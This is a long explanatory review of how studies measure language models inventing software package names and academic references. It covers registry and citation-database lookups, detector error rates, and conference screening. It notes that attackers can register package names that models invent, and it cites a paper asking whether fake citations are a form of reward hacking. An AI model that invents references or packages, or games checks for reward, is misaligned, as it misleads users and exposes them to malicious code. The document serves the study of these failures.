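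The best threshold for blocking a package depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a package is bad, F the harm from blocking a good one and M the harm from letting a bad one through. Blocking is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). The threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally harmful, and 0.1 if letting a bad package through is nine times as harmful as blocking a good one.

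Probabilities are most useful for names that exist, because a lookup passes an invented name once an attacker has registered it. Hillah and colleagues therefore also examine the package's entry on PyPI. A package registered within the past 180 days with only one release gets a probability of 0.40. A recent package with no named author gets 0.30, and one with an empty or one-word description gets 0.25. When several of these apply, the detector uses the highest instead of multiplying them, because they all depend on the package being new and so are not independent.

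They suggest that a cautious user might send anything above 0.20 for human review and automatically block anything above 0.90. A new package with no named author would go to a reviewer, and a name missing from PyPI, which scores 0.98, would be blocked.

The detector also records how much new findings should change each probability. It treats 0.30 as if someone had already examined ten such packages and found three bad. If a reviewer then finds one more to be harmless, the probability falls to 3/11, or 0.27. After twenty harmless ones, it falls to 3/30, or 0.10. The 0.98 for a missing name counts as 98 bad cases out of 100, so twenty harmless ones would only reduce it to 98/120, or 0.82.

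The evidence that these probabilities are accurate is thin. Hillah and colleagues collected 600 programs by asking six models to use obscure or invented libraries. The additional rules flagged ten programs that the lookup had passed. All ten flags came from two packages, neither of which the researchers judged malicious. Six came from a single prompt that told the models to use a library called pyzenith, so the models had not invented that name.

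Hillah and colleagues also measured the average gap between the stated probabilities and the share of flags that were correct. It was 0.016 for the lookup alone and 0.029 with the additional rules. The first figure mostly reflects the difference between a stated 0.98 or 0.99 and 1. Like the perfect precision and recall on the ordinary tasks, it means little, because the labels came from the same lookup. By those labels, the ten additional flags were all false alarms. The experiment shows that the new rules flag packages that a lookup passes, but it doesn't show that 0.30 is the right probability for them. The team describes the 0.30 as engineering judgement that it hopes to replace with data.

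Reporting probabilities doesn't avoid Ovcharov's objection either. A 0.98 probability that an item is fabricated may be reasonable for a package name missing from PyPI, but it would have been badly wrong for a provision missing from the incomplete Ukrainian database, where most misses were real provisions. The right probability depends on the oracle's coverage, so somebody still has to measure that coverage.

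The three views lead to different answers on four questions:

- Does an item's absence from the records show that the model invented it?
- Does a label remain right after the records change?
- Is an output that passes the check correct in the sense that the user cares about?
- Does training on these labels teach a model the behaviour its developers intended, or only how to pass the check?

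## Package registries: does a missing name mean an invented package?

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large measurement of invented package names, two years before *LLM Ghostbusters*. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions in Python, gave 14 of them questions in JavaScript too, and collected 576,000 answers. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The rest were coding tasks that a Llama 2 model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

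To work out which packages each answer relied on, the team searched for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, but these appeared in only about 7 percent of the output. So they also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then repeated the original question and asked which packages would help.

Nearly all the names came from these follow-up questions. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python names were in install commands. The study therefore mostly measures which packages models name when asked for a list, and these can differ from the ones they name unprompted. For CodeLlama 7B, 16 percent of the names in Python install commands were missing from PyPI, compared with 26 percent of all its Python names.

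Spracklen and colleagues compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024, and counted any name not on the lists as invented. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were missing. Excluding repeats, 205,474 different names were missing. The rate averaged 5.2 percent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent in Python and 4.00 percent in JavaScript.

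The researchers call their rates a lower bound because attackers may already have registered some invented names, which would put those names on the lists. But real names can also be missing from the lists, and counting them as invented raises the rates.

### Real names that fail the lookup

The simplest example of a real name missing from a registry is a Python standard library module, such as `json` or `os`, which comes with the language and so has no entry on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models by asking them to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. Under ordinary settings, 32.3 percent of the names they recommended for Python were missing from PyPI. Counting standard library modules as valid lowered the figure to 24.7 percent.

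This error was 9.4 percentage points when the models reviewed and revised their own lists, but 2.8 points when the prompt included related package names from the registry. Self-revision did slightly better than always choosing the model's most likely next word after the correction (19.0 percent against 19.3) but worse before it (28.4 percent against 27.4), though both gaps are within the variation between runs. Churilov looked for the same error and found no standard-library modules among the names that earlier versions of the study had counted as invented.

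Import names cause more trouble because they can differ from the names used to install packages. A programmer who wants to read YAML, a common format for settings, installs `PyYAML` but writes `import yaml`. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* treats these as the names of two different things.

No general rule converts between module names and package names. Spracklen and colleagues point out that different packages can contain modules with the same name. For example, `opencv-python` and `opencv-python-headless` both provide `cv2`. They therefore asked the models for package names instead of reading the import lines. Researchers who do read import lines need a table of known pairs. Hillah and colleagues used fifteen pairs, and Churilov used a public table of about 1,157.

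In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) report how much these details affected their detector, which checks the packages in a model's code and makes the model try again if any look invented. With the first version, the model's response still contained a flagged name after its retries on 55 of 70 prompts (79 percent). That version searched the whole response for names, so it picked up ordinary English words and abbreviations such as the `np` in `import numpy as np`. Restricting the search to code and parsing it properly reduced the share to 57 percent, and adding a table of 24 import names reduced it to 30 percent.

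The table probably doesn't explain all of that last drop. Raj and Sahu fixed a software mismatch in their classifier at the same time, and the sets of prompts overlapped but weren't identical. In a later run on 300 prompts, the table changed the lookup only 29 times. Still, most of the alarms in the first version came from the detector, not the model.

A name can also be missing because the package was deleted. Spracklen and colleagues used download records to find 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were no longer there. Only 133 of them were among the 76,489 different Python names they had counted as invented, so deleted packages explain almost none of the missing names.

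Names from the wrong language were more common, with 6,705 of the same 76,489 names, or 8.7 percent, belonging to real JavaScript packages on npm. "Absent" is the right label for these names on PyPI, and a user who tries to install one with pip faces the same risk as with an invented name. But using a JavaScript package's name in Python is a different mistake from making up a name. Misspellings don't explain most of the misses either, since only 13.4 percent of the names were within two characters of a real package's name.

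### Repeating the measurement on live registries

Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each question once, producing 199,840 answers. In the first three versions of the study, Churilov checked names against the package lists that Spracklen's team had published, and reported that between 4.62 and 6.10 percent of package mentions were invented. For the fourth version, from November 2026, Churilov checked the live registries instead, and the new results replace all the earlier ones.

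Churilov counted a name as missing only if two sources both lacked it in two rounds of lookups, on 7 and 8 November. For PyPI, the sources were two of the registry's interfaces, one for package details and one for the list of files that pip downloads. For npm, they were the registry itself and deps.dev, a separate index of open-source packages.

By then the answers were more than six months old, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the date of the answer. For example, a name in an April answer was still invented if the package was only created in June. For answers from batch jobs, only the job's start and finish times were known. If a package was created between those times, Churilov labelled its name unknown.

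Churilov wrote these rules down before the first live lookup, which reduces the risk of choosing rules to suit the results. They included the rule for import names, which affected the results most. The plan was in a private repository, so the evidence for the timing is Churilov's own record.

Every model's rate fell. The table shows how many mentions the earlier versions counted as invented, how many Churilov removed for each reason, and how many were left.

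| Model | Counted before | Import names | Already existed | Invalid names | Unknown | Other | Counted now | Rate before | Rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,394 | 189 | 51 | 44 | 11 | 1 | 1,098 | 4.62% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,866 | 202 | 63 | 169 | 23 | 2 | 1,407 | 5.41% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,974 | 207 | 77 | 49 | 14 | 2 | 1,625 | 5.80% | 4.77% |
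| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,531 | 164 | 63 | 36 | 15 | 2 | 1,251 | 5.89% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,190 | 144 | 45 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 982 | 6.10% | 5.02% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned packages about 30,200 times, and the old lists marked 1,394 of those mentions as invented. Of these, 189 were correct import names of real packages. Another 51 referred to packages that existed when the model named them but were too new for the lists. A further 44 were names that no registry would accept, for example because they contained a space. Churilov could not determine whether 11 were invented, and one was a different spelling of a real package. Removing these 296 leaves 1,098 mentions.

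Most of these corrections didn't need a live registry. Only the 51 newer packages and the 11 unknowns depended on the new lookups. Better extraction and a table of import names would have made the other 234 corrections even with the old lists. The same is true across all five models, where outdated lists account for 299 of the 1,592 corrections and import names for 906.

Those 906 mentions involved only 54 different names. Import-name errors are concentrated in popular libraries because models use those libraries so often. A short table can therefore remove most of these errors, but leaving out one popular library can noticeably raise every model's rate.

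This also affects claims about names that several models invent. Such names attract attackers because one malicious package could reach users of all the models. The earlier data contained 121 PyPI names that all five models seemed to have invented, but 26 of them came only from correct import statements, which is why the models agreed on them. After all the corrections, 88 PyPI names and 16 npm names remained.

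The corrections also changed the gaps between models. They removed 169 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's mentions as invalid names, but only 7 of GPT-5.4-mini's. As a result, the gap between Sonnet and Haiku shrank from about 0.8 percentage points to 0.5. The ranking of the five models stayed the same, but the corrections could easily have swapped two closely matched models.

In Churilov's counts, 2,282 of the 3,445 different names missing from the old lists, or 66 percent, were invented. Removing extraction noise, invalid names and known import names left 2,464 names, of which 93 percent were invented. A missing name is therefore good evidence of an invented package, provided that the program has first removed everything that isn't a package name.

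Import names missing from the table of 1,157 still count as inventions, which raises the rates. The program also misses every package after the first in a `pip install` command, which may lower them. Churilov doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, since their rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent and the earlier commercial average of 5.2 percent. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 3.59 percent covers only Python, while the new rates combine Python and JavaScript. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest Python rate of the five 2026 models, at 4.38 percent, which is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. Its JavaScript rate was 2.04 percent, about half of GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00 percent.

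The two studies also collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import lines, while most of the names in the 2024 study came from asking the models for a list. The 2024 rates also lack the later corrections. These differences are large enough to hide an improvement or make one appear where none occurred.

Import names may also explain part of a disagreement about whether models invent more package names in Python or JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues found a higher average rate in JavaScript (21.3 percent) than in Python (15.8 percent), whereas Churilov found rates 2.3 to 3.5 points higher in Python for all five models. Churilov rejects import names as the explanation because the gap remained after the import-name correction. They could still contribute, because rarer Python import names missing from the correction table are still counted as invented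 packages, while JavaScript code normally imports a package under its npm name.

Comparisons within one study are safer. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.80 percent, close to those of Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. At least one large open model had therefore closed the wide gap between open and commercial models seen in 2024, but small ones had not. The models that Djire and colleagues tested were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and their rates ranged from 16.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 47.9 percent for the smallest Qwen model. Newer models are now in use, and their rates may be different.

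### What to divide by

The rate of invented packages depends on whether a researcher divides by package mentions or by answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and mentions 200 packages. Ten of the packages are invented, and all ten appear in the same two answers. Then 5 percent of the mentions are invented, and 2 percent of the answers contain an invented package.

Churilov reports both a rate per mention and a rate per answer. The choice matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which refused 31.5 percent of the questions. A refusal here means any response without usable code, whether or not the model objected to the task. Refusals contain no package names, so they lower the rate per answer but don't affect the rate per mention. The last column of the table divides each model's rate per answer by the share of questions it didn't refuse, which removes this effect.

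| Model | Questions refused | Invented share of mentions | Answers with an invented package | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

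GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention and the best rate per answer, although its per-answer lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance. It falls in the middle in the last column, which excludes refusals and so shows programmers how often a usable answer will contain an invented package. This comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because the questions GPT-5.4-mini refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

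A similar choice arises when models list packages for many prompts. Djire and colleagues calculate a pooled rate,

(invented names across all prompts) / (all names across all prompts),

and also an average rate, for which they work out the invented share for each prompt and take the mean. If a model lists ten names for one prompt, eight of them invented, and two real names for another, the pooled rate is 8/12, or 67 percent. The average rate is (80 + 0)/2, or 40 percent. Long lists count for more in the pooled rate.

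The pooled and average rates can rank models in opposite orders. The smallest DeepSeek model had a higher pooled rate than Llama 3.1 8B, at 39.2 percent against 29.7 percent, but did better on the average rate, at 21.9 percent against 26.5 percent. One reason is that the average counts a prompt as zero when the model names no packages. The DeepSeek model named few packages, so these zeros probably lowered its average.

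Studies differ in what they count as an invented package. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) includes packages first registered after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned their names and must have guessed them. If a model's training data ends in December 2023, somebody registers a package in June 2024, and the model names it in January 2025, Krishna and colleagues would count the name as invented, but Churilov would count it as real. The first definition is better for studying what a model knows, while the second better reflects what happens when somebody runs the install command.

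They also report the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package, whereas the earlier study reported the share of package names that were invented. Their rates for eleven models ranged from 0.22 percent to 46.15 percent. GPT-4o's rate of 3.52 percent in Python is therefore not directly comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent in the earlier study.

Failed lookups can also be counted as invented packages. In the Go programming language, a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of Go install commands, counts a package as invented if its address cannot be reached. A temporary server outage would therefore add to the model's error rate, whereas Churilov would record the result as unknown.

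### Ordinary questions and leading ones

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on what the models are asked. Using their table of import names, Hillah and colleagues found no invented packages in the 1,134 programs that six models wrote for ordinary tasks. Without the table, they would have counted `cv2` and `dateutil` as invented and reported the same false hallucination rate for every model, because the two names appeared equally often in each model's code.

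A count of zero is consistent with a small true rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is about 0.3 percent here. The six models all answered the same 189 tasks, so the programs were not independent and the real limit is somewhat higher.

Even so, the result from Hillah and colleagues is far below Churilov's. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented no packages on Hillah and colleagues' ordinary tasks, but 5.1 percent of its Python answers in Churilov's study contained an invented package. The most likely reason is the choice of tasks. Hillah and colleagues took theirs from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that rely on well-known libraries and often specify which library to use. Many of Churilov's questions came from the descriptions of individual packages, some of them little known. Across all five models, about 5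 percent of package mentions in answers to those questions were invented, compared with 2 to 3 percent for questions from Stack Overflow.

At the other extreme, Hillah and colleagues asked the same models to use obscure or invented libraries, and 244 of the 600 programs, or 41 percent, imported a package that did not exist. In many cases the prompt had supplied the name. Krishna and colleagues call this "induced" hallucination, and call it "natural" when the model comes up with the name itself. They found that induced cases were nearly twice as common, though they tried fewer prompts of that kind. A registry lookup labels both kinds the same way, so you have to check the prompt to tell whether the model invented the name or accepted it.

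### Scoring a detector against its own oracle

Hillah and colleagues' lookup-only detector gets a perfect score, but they call it a "degenerate upper bound". It uses the same records and table of import names as the labels, so it would match the labels even if they were wrong.

Such a test can even give a better detector a lower score. Suppose the table of import names lacks ten real libraries, so the lookup labels all ten as invented. A detector that uses the same table also flags them and scores 100 percent. A detector with a fuller table correctly accepts the ten libraries, and the test records ten mistakes.

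Similarly, when Hillah and colleagues added their rules for suspicious packages already on PyPI, the ten additional flags lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.917 to 0.898. The score would have fallen even if one of those packages had been malicious.

Measuring an oracle's accuracy requires evidence from outside the oracle. Churilov rechecked the old package lists this way, using newer records, creation dates and a table of import names to find their mistakes. Neither Churilov nor Hillah and colleagues report a similar test of the live lookups. In such a test, people would take a sample of names that the lookup had labelled as absent and search for each one under other names and in other registries.

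## Citation databases: does an unmatched reference mean an invented one?

A reference can match a real work in some details and not in others, whereas a package name either matches an entry on PyPI or doesn't. A feature in Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to one of his own 2021 preprints. The title resembled the real one, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A program that accepts similar titles would label this reference as real, while one that also checks the journal and DOI would label it as fake.

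### How a program matches a reference

Reference styles vary, so a program that splits a reference into its parts can easily mistake a book title for a chapter title, or run the title and journal name together.

If a reference has a DOI, the program looks it up and compares the title on record with the title in the reference. But many references have no DOI. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test set for citation checkers, only 46 percent of the real references to recent machine-learning papers included one.

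Without a DOI, the program has to search by title and decide whether any result is close enough. CheckIfExist, Abbonato's tool, puts both titles in lower case, removes everything except letters and digits, and calculates

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer title),

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. For example, it takes four edits to turn "Sleep and memory in older adults" into "Sleep and memory in younger adults". The longer title has 29 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/29, or 86 percent, although these would be two different papers.

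A correct reference can score much lower. *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers* has 57 letters and digits. If an author leaves out the subtitle, only 19 remain, and the similarity is 33 percent. A cut-off of 80 percent would reject this reference, although it would accept the wrong sleep study.

Authors provide a second check. CheckIfExist takes the surnames in the database record and calculates what share of them appear in the reference. If the title score is above 80 but the author score is below 90, the tool's confidence is

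title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score).

A reference with a perfect title match and half of the right authors therefore scores 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75, before deductions for particular mistakes. If the match is doubtful, the tool checks its two other databases and adds ten points if at least two authors appear in all three databases.

Abbonato tuned these numbers to separate real references from known fabrications, but Kim and colleagues point out that the tool came without a test set or accuracy figures.

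Whether a real reference has a match also depends on the databases searched. According to Abbonato, Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, while Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex covers the most, but the quality of its records is uneven. A report hosted only on a ministry's website may be in none of them, and a database may list a Russian book under its Russian title when the reference gives the title in English.

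### How many references fail to match

The largest study of invented references shows how often ordinary references fail to match. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They first searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 percent and left about 5.4 million references unmatched.

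The researchers examined some of the unmatched references by hand and found two common causes. Some references were to non-academic work, such as news articles, and in other cases the program had misread the title. Removing the non-academic references with GPT-4o-mini reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 percent, and extracting the remaining titles again, more carefully, reduced it to 1.54 percent. These two steps eliminated more than two-thirds of the original misses before the team consulted another database.

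Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if it had a clear record there, or if several papers cited a work with that title. The references that were still unmatched included real works. Zhao and colleagues expect their method to miss some publications from small venues and some references in heavily mathematical papers. It also works poorly in fields where references usually leave out the title.

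### Counting only the excess

Zhao and colleagues don't treat all the remaining references as invented. They assume that the unmatched share before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases, and they attribute only the later increase to language models. If N is the number of references, u the current unmatched share and b the earlier one, the estimated number of invented references is

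N × (u − b).

Suppose 1.0 percent of references used to be unmatched, and 1.3 percent of a million new references are unmatched. The estimate is then 1,000,000 × (0.013 − 0.010) = 3,000 invented references. The researchers make the same kind of comparison with a regression.

This calculation estimates how many references are invented, but not which ones. In the example, about 3,000 of the 13,000 unmatched references are invented, so each has about a 23 percent chance of being invented. Zhao and colleagues use probabilities of this kind to study who cites invented works.

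Subtracting the earlier rate also removes fabrications unrelated to language models. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* traces a non-existent work on education that looked like a typical chatbot invention. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 had already cited it.

The study covers three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers. The table gives the study's estimates for August 2025.

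| Collection | References examined, all years | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Their monthly estimates stop in August, so this total assumes that the trends continued until December. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August count, but the researchers examined only a tenth of its recent papers. That sample averaged fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27 percent of 300,000 is about 800, so the figure of 8,140 appears to be an estimate for the whole archive.

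The method depends on the rate of ordinary failures staying the same, but that rate could rise for reasons unrelated to language models. For example, databases take time to add new publications, so works cited in 2025 have had less time to appear in them than works cited in 2021. Authors may also cite more datasets and web pages than they used to.

Such changes are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022 in all four collections. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern. The researchers report similar estimates from several alternative calculations.

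Zhao and colleagues call their total conservative because they count only references whose titles don't exist. If a model gives a real title with invented authors, the title search succeeds and the reference counts as real. Such references make the estimate too low, but an increase in ordinary search failures would inflate it.

Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Reviewers are therefore more likely to see a single invented reference in a long list of real ones than an obviously fake list. Authors who cited invented works tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62 percent less before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers.

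Existing checks stopped few of the invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references still got past moderation. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3 percent of the suspect references remained in the journal version. Some of these may have been real works missing from the databases, so the preprints' authors would have had no reason to remove them.

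### Labelling individual references

An audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 labels individual references. The audit defines fabricated references as those "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication", as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The team examined 2.47 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026.

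*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the audit's method with that of Zhao and colleagues. The audit checked the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million in the papers, that had a DOI or a PubMed number. A program looked up each identifier and compared the record with the reference. If they disagreed, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team then screened the suspicious cases with a language model and validated the results by hand. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the team used the model to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, such as abbreviated titles.

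The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, The Decoder reports. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, a September 2026 paper by the same team, describes an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

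These counts are far lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, whose PubMed Central estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the audit's total for more than three years. The two studies cover somewhat different sets of papers, but the audit's stricter method probably explains much of the gap. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried an identifier, usually one belonging to an unrelated paper. The audit did not check the 28.5 million references without identifiers, which could include many invented ones.

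Practical Neurology notes that the audit's validation estimated precision (the share of flagged references that were really fabricated) but not recall (the share of fabricated references that were flagged). The audit's count of 4,046 is therefore a minimum, though an editor can still use the audit to investigate particular papers. The audit also doesn't show who or what invented each reference, and it lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct among the possible causes.

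### How often checkers are wrong

Testing a checker requires references whose status is already known. Kim and colleagues made most of theirs by altering real references, so they knew the right label without consulting the databases that the checkers use. For instance, they swapped two papers' authors or replaced a working DOI with a broken one. They also had models write fictional references and collected 108 invented ones from published papers. The full set has 2,526 references, 1,036 of them correct, and covers 14 kinds of error.

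The table shows results for a selection of checkers on the main public part of the set.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
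| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references when it had access to databases, but it also wrongly flagged more correct ones. Kim and colleagues found that models with this access tended to flag a reference as invented as soon as one search returned nothing. Most models working from memory were too quick to flag papers published after their training data ended.

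The best result came from running bibtex-updater, a rule-based program, and passing only the uncertain cases to a model. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test set, so they treat this result as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

The test is also easier than real use because it contains almost no obscure books, government reports or foreign-language articles, which are the real works that a database search is most likely to miss. Kim and colleagues included a correct reference only if its title appeared in at least two databases, and they took nearly all the correct references from major machine-learning conferences.

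When invented references are rare, most flags can be wrong even if a checker flags only a small share of real references. At the 0.39 percent invented share that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, 100,000 references would include 390 invented ones. The best combination in the table would catch 386 of these, but it would also flag 3.7 percent of the 99,610 real references, or about 3,686, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

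The ranking of the checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucination. If an author cites a real paper but names the wrong conference, one checker may report a fabrication and another may accept the reference. Kim and colleagues found that changing the label for such cases changed the ranking, and that conferences had not agreed on a definition of hallucination.

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three real documents. They checked every reference by hand and judged that 71 were correct and 33 had problems, including wrong titles, authors, venues and DOIs.

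| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Correct references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

All five tools wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the correct references, and HalRef flagged three-quarters of them. These rates are much higher than bibtex-updater's, partly because Kim and colleagues supplied each reference already divided into labelled fields, while Badalova and Mayr gave the tools whole PDFs where possible. Badalova and Mayr list inaccurate extraction from PDFs among the main practical problems, along with gaps in the databases. HalRef also expects papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may have raised its rate. The test used only three documents, so the order of the tools could easily change in another test.

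### Screening conference papers

Conferences began to use such checkers after invented references had passed peer review. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found invented references in 53 of them. Another conference, ICLR 2026, ran an automatic checker on its submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, it rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without review, and reported a significant rate of wrong flags. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

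The word "confirmed" matters because a long reference list gives a checker many chances to be wrong. If a checker wrongly flags 3.7 percent of real references, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an honest paper with 40 references gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.963⁴⁰ ≈ 0.78.

About four in five honest papers would therefore be flagged for a second look, so a conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject most honest ones.

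A person who rechecks an unmatched reference still has to decide how serious an error is. Tay, writing for a university library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent said they copied reference entries without checking them. Copied entries can contain other people's mistakes, so a wrong year or a missing author is weak evidence that a model invented the reference.

### Checking by hand

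In *Testing Our Foundations*, a study of computing-education research, people made the final decision on every reference. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027; online September 2026) used records from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes most of the field's main conferences. They started with 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021 and searched for each one among the ACM's own publications, first by DOI and then by title.

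The search linked 39,620 references to an ACM record. A program found 1,278 of these whose author lists disagreed with the record. The researchers discarded 450 that the program had linked to the wrong publication, then examined the other 828 by hand. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the ACM's data was wrong. For example, the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variations, and 225 had errors in the authors' names that might point to a fabrication.

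The other 73,968 references had no match, mostly because they cited works from other publishers. Denny and colleagues kept only the 904 that listed a computing-education venue, searched for their titles in Semantic Scholar, and found no match for 239.

This left 464 candidates, 225 with suspicious authors and 239 with unmatched titles. The researchers searched for each one online and removed those with a credible record. A second person then checked the rest in databases, on publishers' pages and through general web searches. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no matching publication and some detail was demonstrably false. For example, one reference gave a page number on which no paper in the named proceedings begins.

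Only 30 of the 464 candidates met this standard. Even if all 30 came from the 239 unmatched titles, only about 13 percent of those titles would be confirmed fabrications. Churilov's corrected figure for missing package names was 93 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Denny and colleagues required more proof and included papers written before ChatGPT, but an unmatched title is clearly much weaker evidence of fabrication than a missing package.

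Restricting the search to a few venues made it possible to prove some references false, because a conference's proceedings have a complete table of contents, while no complete list exists of every paper ever published. If a reference places a paper in those proceedings and the paper isn't there, the reference is wrong, even if a similar paper exists elsewhere.

Of the 30 references, 13 were entirely invented and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. A program that checked only titles, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have accepted all 17.

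### Are invented references becoming rarer?

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (28 November 2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Recent tests give this some support. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55 percent of the references in literature reviews written by GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references.

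Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that by September 2026 the fitted trend across 20 models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Individual models can still perform badly under this definition, and some still invented references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion. It asked models to supply references for passages of biomedical text, then checked the details as well as whether each paper existed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) also describes the problem in newer models as reduced but not eliminated.

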